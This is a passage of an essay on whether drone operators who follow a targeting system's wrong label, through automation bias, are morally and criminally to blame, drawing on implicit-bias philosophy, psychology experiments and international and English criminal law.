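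Holroyd also argues that control can be indirect. People can't play the piano well just by deciding to, but they can decide to practise. Similarly, they can reduce the effect of an implicit bias by planning a response in advance. In one experiment by Webb, Sheeran and Pepper, participants planned to respond especially quickly when a computer test paired Muslim names with words about peace. They became about as fast as they were with Scottish names. Simply trying to suppress a bias works less well, because it can come back more strongly when the effort stops.

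A drone operator might plan to look at the roof of every vehicle before reading its label. These experiments did not involve advice from machines, so it is uncertain how much the plan would help. An operator who doesn't know about the bias also has no reason to make such a plan, and Holroyd accepts this limit on deliberate strategies.

If an operator shows weak automation bias by never opening the video feed, not knowing about the bias is a poor excuse. The operator only needed to know that the software could be wrong and that the video offered a way to check it. Similarly, a driver who changes lanes without looking can't plead ignorance of research on attention.

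A common human limit is a better excuse for an operator who looked at the video but didn't notice the luggage. Like the students in the spacecraft study who misreported readings they had opened, this operator presumably believes they have checked. They have no reason to look again because they have no sign that the first look failed.

*Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, Neil Levy's summary of a paper he published in 2016, reaches a more lenient conclusion than Holroyd. Levy agrees that control doesn't require awareness. A witty person can be surprised by their own joke and still be responsible for it, because the joke responded to the mood and details of the conversation. But he thinks implicit attitudes respond too patchily to reasons for people to have that kind of control. If an employer's bias leads him to hire a less qualified man over a better qualified woman, his insensitivity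 to her merits is what makes the choice sexist. Levy concludes that if responsibility requires control, such an employer is usually not responsible for the sexism of the choice.

Likewise, the approval is wrongful because the operator was insensitive to the luggage. But Levy's argument requires a systematic failure to respond to reasons. If a single failure to notice something were enough, the argument would excuse almost all negligence. The experiments on automation bias don't show that people generally fail in this systematic way, since in some of them most people rejected the machine's wrong advice. The argument would be stronger for an operator who had tried for months to check labels but hardly ever noticed contrary evidence.

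In an accompanying piece, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy warns against trusting our intuitions about such cases. He suspects that we imagine biased people as having a hidden belief, when they have something much less coherent. We may make the same mistake about the operator if we imagine someone who thinks the machine's judgment is better and can't be bothered to check, when the operator may have had no such thought.

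Holroyd, however, thinks even an automatic response can reflect what a person cares about. She cites research by Devine and colleagues in which people who valued unprejudiced behaviour for its own sake showed less implicit bias than those who also worried about what others would think. The difference held even when a demanding second task left them little capacity for conscious control.

Skitka found that students who felt relieved of responsibility tended to make more commission errors, which hints at something similar. If the drone operator had come to treat the label as making the decision for them, they could have questioned that attitude without knowing anything about automation bias.

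### When most people would have made the same mistake

Brink and Nelkin point out that when we blame someone, we find fault with the person as well as the act. So it seems to matter how common the mistake is. If most competent operators would have approved the attack, approving it doesn't seem to reveal anything bad about this operator.

How strongly a mistake suggests carelessness depends on how often careful operators make it too. Suppose half of all operators are careful and half are careless, and the careless ones miss luggage like this 80 per cent of the time.

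| How often careful operators miss the luggage | Probability that an operator who missed it is careless |
|---|---|
| 5% | 94% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 50% |

In the last row, the mistake tells us nothing about the operator, because careful and careless people make it equally often.

This would be a good reason not to call the operator a careless person. But people can be to blame for a careless act that is out of character. A driver who has been careful for 20 years and then hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame for the collision, even if most drivers have read a message at the wheel.

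A mistake can also be common because few people try to avoid it, as when nearly all the analysts in a unit approve targets without opening the files. To support an excuse, we would need to know how often people fail when they make a real effort.

The criminal law takes a similar approach to threats. Brink and Nelkin cite the American Model Penal Code, which excuses someone who acted under a threat that a person of "reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. It isn't enough that most people would have given in. By analogy, we should ask what a reasonably attentive operator could have noticed. If many people who tried hard still missed the luggage, that is evidence that it was hard to notice, but it doesn't settle how much attention we may demand from someone about to approve a killing.

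Even so, the argument from commonness is right in one important respect. An operator who catches 95 per cent of wrong labels and encounters 50 of them in a career has only about an 8 per cent chance (0.95<sup>50</sup>) of catching them all, if the misses are independent. The operator is able to catch wrong labels, and would probably catch any particular one, but is likely to miss at least one over a career.

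The fair-opportunity principle doesn't clearly settle this. The operator had a fair opportunity to reject the label that led to the deaths, but little chance of a perfect record over a whole career, however hard they tried. The best answer may be to reduce the blame. The operator still failed to use an ability they had, but we could not have expected continued effort to prevent every mistake.

### A task that people do badly

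An operator may also have had normal abilities but little chance to use them. Armies ask people to watch reliable software for hours and catch its rare mistakes, which people tend to do badly. Being given such a task can affect the operator's own blame, which is a separate question from who should answer for setting it.

Brink and Nelkin describe how a person's abilities and situation can interact. Adolescents are worse than adults at resisting peer pressure, so the same pressure may excuse an adolescent but not an adult. Similarly, an operator might easily notice luggage when rested but miss it in the ninth hour of a shift. It would therefore be a mistake to assess the operator's competence and the shift separately, because a competent operator may not have had a fair chance at this task even if the shift was tolerable for most others.

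Brink and Nelkin also suggest that a person may need less ability to be held responsible for a very clear wrong. An operator who missed suitcases piled high on a roof has a weaker excuse than one who missed a faint shape, even at the end of the same shift.

Blaming the army more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the operator less. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others from his platoon, raped a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he remained on duty. Schieman argues that Green's leaders were to blame for this, but Green's blame was largely independent of theirs.

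Green's case shows that commanders can be blamed for a killing without reducing the soldier's blame. But his leaders' failure did not make it harder for him to refrain from murder. A badly designed monitoring job does make it harder for an operator to avoid a wrongful killing, so the institution's fault can help excuse the operator even though it did not help excuse Green.

But operators can sometimes compensate for a bad task. The Model Penal Code denies the excuse of duress to people who were responsible for getting into the situation. Drivers who fall asleep can't steer, but they can be to blame for continuing to drive when they felt drowsy. An operator who realises that they have stopped examining the video can ask someone to take over, or refuse further approvals until they can check properly. If they carry on as before, their inability to concentrate is no longer much of an excuse.

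But people may not realise that their attention has failed. Holroyd, writing on implicit bias, reports that Monteith and colleagues found no convincing evidence that people who considered themselves free of biased responses really were. If operators are similarly poor judges of their own attention, we can't expect many of them to ask for relief in time.

Pressure to agree with a machine is different from automation bias, because people under pressure may defer without trusting the machine at all. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, a system that makes recommendations about prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk being flagged as "overprescribers" and could even lose their licences. A drone operator who fears punishment for holding fire might appeal to duress. But the threat would have to be more than a person could fairly be expected to resist, and a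 bad performance review does not meet that standard when the target may be a family car.

### Where the comparison with implicit bias fails

In *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions* (2015), Holroyd concludes that responsibility for implicitly biased actions may depend on how implicit biases relate to other flaws in human thinking. Automation bias is one such flaw, but the comparison with implicit bias is limited.

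People in many jobs are at risk of implicit bias, so doing a job does not by itself distinguish the operator from most people with such biases. Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, notes that we do much of our judging and deciding in institutional roles, from teaching and medicine to law enforcement. An interviewer has a duty to assess candidates fairly, just as an operator has a duty to assess targets.

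The more important difference is that the operator can see where the influence comes from. The operator can compare the label on the screen with the video, and checking the label for mistakes is a large part of the job. An interviewer can't identify the association that makes a CV look weaker, and may have no comparable way to check a first impression. The operator therefore has less of an excuse in this respect.

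In another respect, the operator has more of an excuse. Holroyd draws on Nomy Arpaly's suggestion that people often maintain prejudiced beliefs out of ill will or moral indifference. Following a wrong label needn't involve any hostility to the people in the car. The operator might have made the same mistake about a car carrying their own relatives. Such an operator may still have been careless with other people's lives, but that is different from regarding those lives as less valuable.

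The biases also have different origins. Implicit biases come at least partly from a culture that no single person designed, while the operator's army chose the software, the screen and the length of the shift. This doesn't excuse an operator who had a good chance to check. But someone could have improved that chance before the attack, so it would be odd to treat the operator's limits as simply a fact of nature.

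### When the excuse succeeds

A full excuse based on a common human limit is hard to establish. If the limit would have prevented any properly trained and reasonably attentive operator from recognising the luggage, there may be no fault to excuse. If such an operator could have recognised it, this one probably had at least some opportunity to do so, and the limit is more likely to reduce the blame than to remove it.

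There is still some room for a full excuse. The operator may have fallen short of what the role requires while making a sincere attempt to meet it. It would have to be true that:

- they made a real attempt to check the vehicle;
- the bias, or conditions such as exhaustion, kept them from taking in the evidence, and they had no sign that this had happened; and
- they were not to blame for being in that condition, and had no good reason to stop or ask for help.

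An operator might open the video, examine the vehicle for as long as the situation allows and still see what the label led them to expect. That operator could meet these conditions, and would then not deserve blame for the deaths. They might still feel something worse than a bystander's sadness, like the truck driver in the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, who kills a child through no fault of his own.

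An operator who only glanced at the video is not fully excused. If they had 30 seconds and used two, the label's influence may explain why two seconds felt like enough, but they could have used the rest. They should get less blame than an operator who ignored the video, and less still if they were late in a long shift.

If the operator had time to open the video but never did, the bias is at most a modest mitigating factor. It may explain why checking seemed unnecessary, but the operator was able to check, knew how, and could have held fire until they had done so.

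The argument from unawareness doesn't help an operator who saw the luggage, recognised it as a sign of a civilian car and approved the attack because the software indicated otherwise. This is strong automation bias, unless they had good enough reason to trust the software over their own eyes. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such deference interferes with the operator's autonomy. We tend to blame people less for choices that are not fully their own, but an operator who failed to exercise independent judgment may still have been able to. The operator would have a stronger excuse if training and daily practice had taught them that overruling the software was not an option, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 had learned to trust their system. Even then, a drone operator who could safely have waited had more opportunity to avoid the killing than a crew that expected a missile to hit them within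 a minute.

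## Does training about the bias make the operator's fault worse?

Many people would judge the drone operator more harshly for approving the attack after a class on automation bias. They may be right, but the claim that training makes the fault worse can mean three things:

- Training removes an excuse. An operator who has learned about the bias can no longer plead ignorance of it. This matters only if ignorance would have excused them, and if they learned enough to do something about the bias.
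- Training raises the standard of care. A careful operator with the training would do things that a careful operator without it would not, such as searching the roof for signs of civilian use. For this to be true, the training must have given operators a skill or information that they could use in the time available.
- Training makes the same lapse more blameworthy. Two operators skip a check that both had to make, and neither has an excuse, but the trained one is still more to blame. For this to be true, something about the lapse itself must be worse, for instance because the trained operator understood the danger and ignored it.

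Strictly speaking, training aggravates the fault only if it makes the same lapse deserve more than the normal blame. Blame has no real units, but suppose that skipping the check normally deserves ten and that ignorance of the bias reduces this by four. An untrained operator then deserves six and a trained one ten. The trained operator deserves more only because they lack the excuse of ignorance. An inquiry that reduced the blame for untrained operators and also raised it above ten for trained ones would count the same ignorance twice, unless it had another reason to think the trained operator's lapse was worse.

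### What an operator ought to have known

The claim about excuses is the easiest to support. In *Who's Responsible for This?*, an essay on implicit bias, Washington and Kelly start from the common practice of excusing people for what they did unknowingly, unless they are responsible for their own ignorance. In one of their examples, Cate eats her roommate's bake-sale cookies while sleepwalking. We would normally excuse her, but not if she had taken a sleeping pill that she knew made her sleepwalk and binge.

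Washington and Kelly's main example is an imaginary hiring committee whose members come from different years. Two of them sincerely oppose racism but have implicit biases they don't know about, and favour applicants with white-sounding names. One is from 1980, before psychologists had done the relevant research. The other is from 2014 and has vaguely heard of implicit bias but never looked into it. They blame the member from 2014 considerably more, because he could and should have known. They compare him to a doctor who loses a patient because she hasn't kept up with new treatments.

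By this reasoning, an operator who was never taught about automation bias isn't automatically excused. Psychologists have published research on the bias since the 1990s, and checking the machine is the operator's job. But unlike doctors, whom we expect to keep up with research themselves, soldiers mostly learn what their army teaches them. An army may even keep its software's error rates secret from operators. The duty to know about the bias therefore falls more on those who plan the training than on the operator.

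Training about the bias adds little to the fault of an operator who never opened the video feed, because ignorance of the bias was already a poor excuse. It matters more for an operator who looked at the video and saw what the label had led them to expect, because someone who had learned about this effect had a reason to check again.

### Negligence and deference

How training affects blame also depends on which kind of automation bias the operator showed. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, as negligence. The operator doesn't mean to harm anyone, but is at fault because their role required them to check, the evidence was available, and skipping the check exposed others to an avoidable risk.

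They illustrate weak bias with an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated system for prescribing drugs. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system increased commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Strong bias, in which people follow the machine after attending to the contrary evidence, involves what Jovchevski and colleagues call epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgment it is. They accept that deferring to a machine may be rational if it clearly outperforms people at a task that people can't check, or can't check in a reasonable time. They object when people follow a machine despite having seen evidence from which they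 concluded, or could have concluded, that it was wrong.

Strong bias is not necessarily the worse fault, since "strong" only means that the bias persists after the person has seen the contrary evidence. An operator who examines the luggage, worries about it and wrongly concludes that the software must be right has at least tried to find out who is in the vehicle, unlike one who never opened the feed. Some cases fall in between, because Jovchevski and colleagues count bias as strong whether the person weighs the contrary evidence or merely registers it. They note that, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, there is little evidence about which of the two people do when they make commission errors.

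The two kinds of bias call for different training. Operators prone to weak bias need to get into the habit of looking for themselves. Those prone to strong bias already look, but they need to learn when to trust their own eyes over the software and to know that they have the authority to act on what they see.

### Why a good record does not justify a particular killing

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer in this way abandon a duty to exercise moral judgment. They start from a well-known objection to autonomous weapons, which is that machines can't appreciate the worth of a human life, so letting them decide to kill disrespects the people they may kill. If this is why armies keep a human in or on the loop, that human must be able to justify each attack with reasons that apply to it, rather than approve whatever the machine proposes.

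If an operator who defers to the software is asked why they approved an attack on a car with luggage on its roof, they can only answer that the software has usually been right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this answer insufficient on its own when lives are at stake. The operator may still follow the software's recommendation after thinking critically about it, but must treat it as something that other evidence can overturn.

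The software's good record is a reason to believe a particular label if the operator knows nothing else about the vehicle, but it doesn't help an operator who has seen luggage on it. In the earlier example, luggage cut the probability that a labelled vehicle was military from 95 to 39 per cent. Most of the vehicles in the software's record had no luggage, so the record is a poor guide to a vehicle with luggage.

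The argument is therefore strongest against operators who rely on the software's overall record despite specific evidence that it is wrong this time. It is weaker against an operator who knows that testers found the software reliable on cars with luggage, because that record covers the case at hand.

Jovchevski and colleagues go further, suggesting that an error due to such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system. This is plausible about the operator, who could have prevented the deaths and whose job was to do so, but less plausible about the attack as a whole. Whoever deploys a weapon with no human check removes the chance that an operator will prevent the deaths.

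Training can make the operator's fault worse. If instructors explained why a human has to approve each attack, the operator can't claim to have thought the job was only to pass on the software's output.

### Does deference make the act less the operator's own?

People act autonomously when they act on beliefs and values that are in some sense their own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong bias interferes with this. If they are right, the same deference to the system might both increase and reduce the operator's blame.

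Much of this tension disappears if we distinguish acting autonomously from being able to. Jovchevski and colleagues mainly ask whether the action is autonomous. But a person can fail to act autonomously on one occasion and still have the ability to, and that ability matters most for blame.

They describe a radiologist who sees that a nodule in a patient's lung has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking. The radiologist is confident that these are warning signs, but discharges the patient because the software has classified the nodule as benign. Acting against one's own judgment in this way is hardly an excuse, even if some philosophers would say that the action was not autonomous. People who drive home after concluding that they are too drunk to drive also act against their own judgment, and we don't blame them less for it.

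The radiologist example doesn't cover people who are unsure of their own judgment and trust the software more. In their case, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's beliefs, including the belief that a system is trustworthy. People who trust the software just as much after it makes repeated errors may not be exercising this capacity adequately. But failing to exercise a capacity is different from lacking it, so this doesn't excuse them either.

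Their argument about institutions is a better reason to reduce blame. If everyone treats the software as objective, rejecting its advice requires a long written justification, and people lose skill and confidence from lack of practice, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. In an experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues (1998), which they cite, 84 students rated advice as more objective and rational when the researchers attributed it to a computer system instead of a human, although the reasoning was identical. An operator who has worked under such conditions for years may be less to blame for deferring, because the army has made independent judgment harder.

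Training can counteract automation bias, but only if daily practice is consistent with it. If operators hear in class that they may overrule the software, but then see a colleague get into trouble for doing so, they will probably learn more from the colleague's experience. These operators still have much of their excuse, even though they know about the bias.

### Knowing about the bias and noticing it

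An operator can know that people trust machines too much and still not notice when they are doing it themselves. An operator who reads the label "military vehicle" and then sees a military vehicle on the video may not sense that the label influenced them. If knowing about the bias doesn't help operators catch it when it happens, it is unclear why that knowledge should increase their blame.

Washington and Kelly accept that people can't control a bias just by learning about it. They still hold some people responsible, because people can take precautions that don't require noticing the bias. A hiring committee can remove the names from CVs before reading them. Cate can't notice that she is sleepwalking, but she could have thought about the cookies before she took the pill. An operator's plan to look at the roof before reading the label is the same kind of precaution.

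The comparison with Cate is limited because she knows from long experience how the pill affects her, while an operator who has only attended a lecture knows how automation bias affects people in general. This general knowledge is a weaker reason to take precautions, though it may be enough when a mistake could kill a family.

Operators can also learn about their own bias from their records, since people can observe that their actions are biased even if they can't detect the bias by introspection (Holroyd 2014). If a log shows that an operator approved 300 labels in a row and opened the video for only ten of them, the operator has evidence about themselves, not just about people in general. Holroyd thinks that whether people are to blame for lacking such awareness depends on why they lack it, which might be because of self-deception or misleading evidence from introspection. An operator who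 avoided the log for fear of what they would find has a worse excuse than one whose army never kept a log.

People may also doubt that a warning applies to them. Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The bias blind spot* (2002) that people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow airport travellers. In a follow-up study, participants who thought themselves better than average insisted that their self-ratings were accurate and objective, even after reading about the bias. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found the same tendency in children.

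Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues explain in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015) that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals it, but judge other people by their behaviour. The researchers measured the blind spot by asking participants how strongly they themselves and the average American showed each of 14 biases. People with a larger blind spot gave less weight to others' advice and benefited less from training against another bias. The blind spot appeared to be independent of intelligence and general decision-making ability, so an army probably couldn't avoid it by choosing intelligent operators.

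These studies suggest that an operator may leave a lecture believing that automation bias is a problem for other operators, though the studies weren't about people who supervise machines. That belief is a weak excuse, just as drivers who think speed limits are for worse drivers are still to blame for speeding. But it weakens the case for aggravation, because an operator who believed this did not skip the check in full knowledge of the risk. Bad results in a simulator are harder to dismiss, because operators can see that they themselves accepted the wrong labels.

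### Training that does not help

It would be unfair to blame operators more because of training that could not have helped them. In Skitka's experiment, students who learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but made as many omission errors as before. If an operator had the same lesson and then overlooked bystanders whom the software had missed, the lesson gives us no reason to expect more of that operator. Coco considers training the most important remedy for the bias, but says it can't remove the danger without organisational and technical changes.

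However, training can be ineffective either because people can't use it or because they don't bother to. If most drivers ignore a sign warning of ice, the sign is ineffective, but they can't use that as a defence. So we should ask whether the training would have helped an operator who took it seriously.

Effective training also makes a mistake stronger evidence of carelessness, because careful operators then make it less often. If drills helped careful operators to spot the luggage but left careless ones no better, an inquiry would have better grounds to suspect a drilled operator who missed it of carelessness. This isn't aggravation, because stronger evidence that an operator was careless doesn't make the carelessness worse.

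Some training even reduces blame. The Patriot crew were trained to trust their system, and it would be perverse to hold that training against them.

### Would greater blame discourage training?

If training increases blame, operators have a reason to avoid training. Washington and Kelly consider a similar worry, that people curious enough to read about implicit bias become open to blame that less curious people escape. Washington and Kelly reply that some roles, such as hiring and teaching, carry a duty to know about the bias, so people in those roles can't avoid blame by staying ignorant. For everyone else, they accept that the well-informed take on the burden first, because someone has to.

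This reply works fairly well for drone operators, since their job is to check labels and the army can make the training compulsory. But the army can't compel them to be open about their mistakes. If superiors or prosecutors could later use poor simulator results against them, operators might hide their errors, and instructors would not learn which ones to work on. An army could keep the results out of disciplinary cases, but this might also hide evidence that an operator knew about a weakness and did nothing about it.

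Baston (2022), in *The Nurturing Stance, Moral Responsibility, and the (Implicit) Bias Blind Spot*, defends a way of holding people responsible without blaming them for what they did. This approach comes from Daphne Brandenburg's work on psychiatric care. If a patient throws a chair because she can't control herself, the staff don't blame her, but they expect her to work on her self-control. If she ignores this expectation, it may become appropriate to blame her. Baston argues that we can treat people with implicit biases the same way, as long as we respect their autonomy and competence.

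This approach suits operators who accept wrong labels in a simulator, because instructors can insist on more practice without treating the mistakes as offences. It is less satisfactory after a real attack, when the relatives of the dead want someone to answer for it. But if an operator refused to practise after repeated mistakes in training, an inquiry could reasonably blame them for that refusal as well as for approving the attack.

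### Four operators

Suppose four operators receive the same wrong label and have 30 seconds to answer the request to fire. Luggage is visible on the video feed, and all four approve the attack. The first was never warned about automation bias, the second has heard a lecture about it, and the third has recently practised with a simulator in which the software mislabelled civilian cars. None of these three opens the feed. The fourth opens it, recognises the luggage as a sign of a civilian car and approves the attack anyway.

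| Operator | Removes an excuse? | Raises the standard of care? | Makes the same lapse worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warned | No | No | No |
| Warned in a lecture | Yes, but a weak one | Only if the lecture taught a way of checking | Only if the operator thought of the warning and ignored it |
| Drilled on the system's failures | Yes | Yes, for the kinds of failure in the drills | Usually |
| Saw the luggage and approved | Depends on the training | Depends on the training | Yes, if the training had ruled out the reason for deferring |

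The operator who was never warned about the bias is to blame if they knew that the software could be wrong and that they could check it against the video. If instructors presented the software as infallible, the instructors deserve much of the blame.

The operator who heard the lecture is only slightly more to blame, if at all. They already had a duty to open the feed, and they learned nothing about this vehicle from the lecture. They would be clearly more to blame if they had remembered the warning during those 30 seconds and decided not to bother opening the feed.

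The case for aggravation is stronger for an operator who has been through the drills. They had seen themselves accept wrong labels and had practised looking for signs that a label was wrong. Skipping the check after that shows more disregard for the people in the car than skipping it without ever having seen the software fail. The case would be weaker if the drills had covered only other kinds of failure.

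But suppose the drilled operator had opened the feed, searched the vehicle as they had practised and still missed the luggage. Their training would count in their favour, because they had used it. They would be less to blame than the operator who had no warning and never looked.

For the operator who saw the luggage, training matters less than what they were thinking. If they suspected that the car was civilian and still approved the attack, they knowingly risked the lives of the people inside. That is worse than what the other three did, even if this operator had never been trained about the bias.

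If an operator sincerely concluded that the software had better information, their blame depends on whether they had good reason to think so. Training can settle this. An operator whose instructors had told them that the software ignores luggage had no good reason to think it had taken the luggage into account. If the instructors had instead taught operators never to trust the video over the label, the instructors would share the blame for an approval that followed their teaching.

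## How does the law treat an operator misled by a machine?

A criminal court must decide whether a drone operator committed a crime before it considers how serious the crime was. Most crimes require a particular mens rea, or state of mind, such as intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. A person who lacked the required state of mind is not guilty of that crime, however many people died. Automation bias matters in court because it affects what operators notice and believe, but it is not a defence in its own right.

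No court appears to have ruled on how automation bias affects an operator's guilt after a lethal attack. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) writes that no one has been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapon systems (AWS) or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Any view of how the law would treat the drone operator is therefore a prediction based on statutes and on cases that don't involve such attacks.

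### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They have knowledge of a circumstance, such as the presence of civilians in a car, if they are aware that it exists.

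Coco applies this standard to two war crimes. The first, in Article 8(2)(b)(i), is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The attacker must have intended civilians to be the object of the attack. An operator who believes the label thinks the car is a military vehicle, so they neither know it is civilian nor intend to attack civilians. Coco expects the machine's error to rule out the required knowledge in most such cases.

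Judges have some flexibility in inferring intent. In the trials of two Congolese militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, the ICC accepted that the indiscriminate nature of an attack can be evidence of intent to attack civilians. The accused must still have known that civilians were in the targeted area. A drone operator watching a town usually knows this, but an operator who picks out one vehicle because they believe it is military is not firing indiscriminately.

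The second crime, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This could apply when the target is military but the software fails to detect civilians nearby. However, a footnote to the court's official list of the elements of crimes requires that the attacker judged the harm to be excessive. An operator who saw no warning and assumed that nobody was there made no such judgment.

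The case against an operator on the loop is weaker still, because it is unclear whether someone who merely fails to stop a drone has attacked anyone. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but instead attacks a bus full of civilians.

According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), people can apparently commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a particular result. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, so letting the drone continue might count as a crime under it. The Rome Statute instead criminalizes the conduct of directing or launching an attack, which is harder to commit by doing nothing.

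### An honest mistake

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. Coco explains that the prosecution then cannot prove its case, because the accused lacked the state of mind that the crime requires.

The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, because the crime depends on what the operator believed. Someone who foolishly takes a car to be military still believes that it is. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) gives the example of a soldier who kills a small child because he mistakes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade. If he honestly believed it was a grenade, he has not committed a war crime, even if his mistake was grossly negligent.

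In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) suggest instead that liability depends on whether relying on faulty AI-generated intelligence was a reasonable mistake. Article 32 does not require a mistake to be reasonable, so Coco and Heller seem to be right about the ICC, though national laws may be stricter.

A mistake also has to concern something that matters to the crime. An operator who knows the car is civilian but is wrong about which family it belongs to still intends to attack civilians.

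An honest mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, but Coco notes that judges can treat an unreasonable mistake as evidence of dishonesty. If the luggage filled half the screen, they may not believe an operator who claims not to have seen it.

A defence lawyer could cite research on automation bias, such as the spacecraft experiment in which some students misreported readings they had opened, to show that people honestly make even glaring mistakes. But this wouldn't establish that this operator made one. If the system's log showed that the operator had zoomed in on the roof, or if the operator had messaged a colleague about the luggage, the prosecution could still argue that the operator was lying.

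At the ICC, training therefore matters mainly as evidence. Judges are less likely to believe that an operator overlooked luggage if the operator had practised spotting it. But if they do believe it, the training makes no difference. The court would have to acquit both an operator who never opened the video feed and one who searched the image carefully and missed the luggage, though the first is much more to blame.

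### Wilful blindness

Some legal systems treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it, which is called wilful blindness. Coco quotes the legal scholar Sarah Finnin's definition, which covers people who realised that a fact was highly probable but purposely avoided confirming it so that they could deny knowing it. Tim McFarland, who has written a book on the law of autonomous weapons, proposed reading the Rome Statute's knowledge requirement to include wilful blindness. The ICC had not adopted this reading when Coco wrote.

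Few operators with automation bias would meet this definition. Someone who skips the video because the label seems sufficient isn't trying to preserve an excuse. Even an operator who had attended a lecture about the bias would have no specific reason to think that this particular vehicle was very likely civilian. An operator might meet the definition if a colleague sent a message saying the car looked like a family's and the operator then kept the feed closed to avoid finding out.

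Even then, Coco doubts this would be enough for a conviction. Treating the operator as if they knew the car was civilian doesn't establish that they intended to make civilians the object of the attack.

### Recklessness

A person is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. Recklessness is generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC, but it is elsewhere. Under the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, people attack civilians "wilfully" if they are uncertain of a result but accept that it may happen, but not if they didn't think about what they were doing. Coco reports that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this broader definition in its judgments on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

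An operator is reckless only if they know of a risk high enough to make this attack unjustified. Knowing that the software could be wrong isn't enough, because no method of identifying targets is perfect and every approval would then be reckless. A general warning that people trust machines too much isn't enough either. But suppose the operator had learned in a briefing that about a third of the "military" labels in this town were wrong, roughly as in the earlier example where one vehicle in ten was military. Approving the attack without looking would then be reckless, even if the operator had no specific reason to doubt this label.

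Experience can also make operators aware of a risk. Heller argues that someone who keeps using an autonomous weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, especially if that behavior broke the laws of war. An operator who had recently seen the software mislabel civilian cars would be in a similar position.

However, Coco points out that automation bias can prevent operators from noticing a risk, in which case they are not reckless. Bo examined this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021). According to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she concluded that in most cases where humans and machines work together, even a standard that requires only foreseeing and accepting possible harm could be too hard to meet for a conviction. One reason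 is that autonomous technology changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

When a victim's status was in doubt, the Galić trial judges required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This test could also help the defence. If many attentive operators would have believed the machine's label under the same conditions, it would be hard to show that no reasonable person could have believed it.

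A recklessness standard can also put the more careful operator in greater legal danger. An operator with weak automation bias who never opens the feed may be unaware of any serious risk, and so not guilty. One with strong bias, who sees the luggage, worries about it and decides to trust the software, knows there is a risk, and may be guilty unless they had good enough reason to think the software was right. If recklessness is the lowest standard of fault, operators therefore have a reason not to check the feed.

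### Negligence

A negligence standard removes this incentive, because people can be negligent about a risk they never noticed. Coco explains that in English law, negligent people fall below the standard of a reasonable person by taking an unjustifiable risk, whether or not they are aware of it. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, sets a higher threshold for negligence. The failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk must be a "gross deviation" from a reasonable person's standard of care.

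The prosecution therefore no longer needs a warning to establish awareness, but a warning can still help its case. Under the Code, a court considers what the accused knew about the situation, so it could expect more careful checking from an operator who had practised finding the software's mistakes.

It is harder to say whether a mistake that most people make can be a gross deviation. The law's reasonable person can be more careful than the average person. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not fitting radios that could receive weather warnings, even though few tugs had them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can fail to take a necessary precaution. This was a civil case, but the same reasoning applies to a unit in which nobody opens the video.

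The argument doesn't work against operators who made a real effort. If 80 per cent of such operators would have missed the luggage under the same conditions, one who missed it can hardly have deviated grossly from reasonable care. A court could hear experts on how many would have missed it, or even see how other operators performed in a simulation. Skitka's figures would be less helpful, because they don't separate students who tried to check the instructions from those who didn't.

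English courts have considered similar failures under gross negligence manslaughter, which covers killings by negligence bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice for several minutes that his patient's breathing tube had come loose. An alarm eventually sounded, but he still didn't find the problem, and the patient died. An expert testified that a competent anaesthetist would have noticed the loose tube within 15 seconds. The House of Lords upheld the conviction. The case against him would have been far weaker if most anaesthetists had needed several minutes.

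*R v Rose* (2017) seems more helpful to an operator who never looked. An optometrist failed to examine images of a boy's eyes properly, and he later died of a condition the images would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because a serious and obvious risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have told her.

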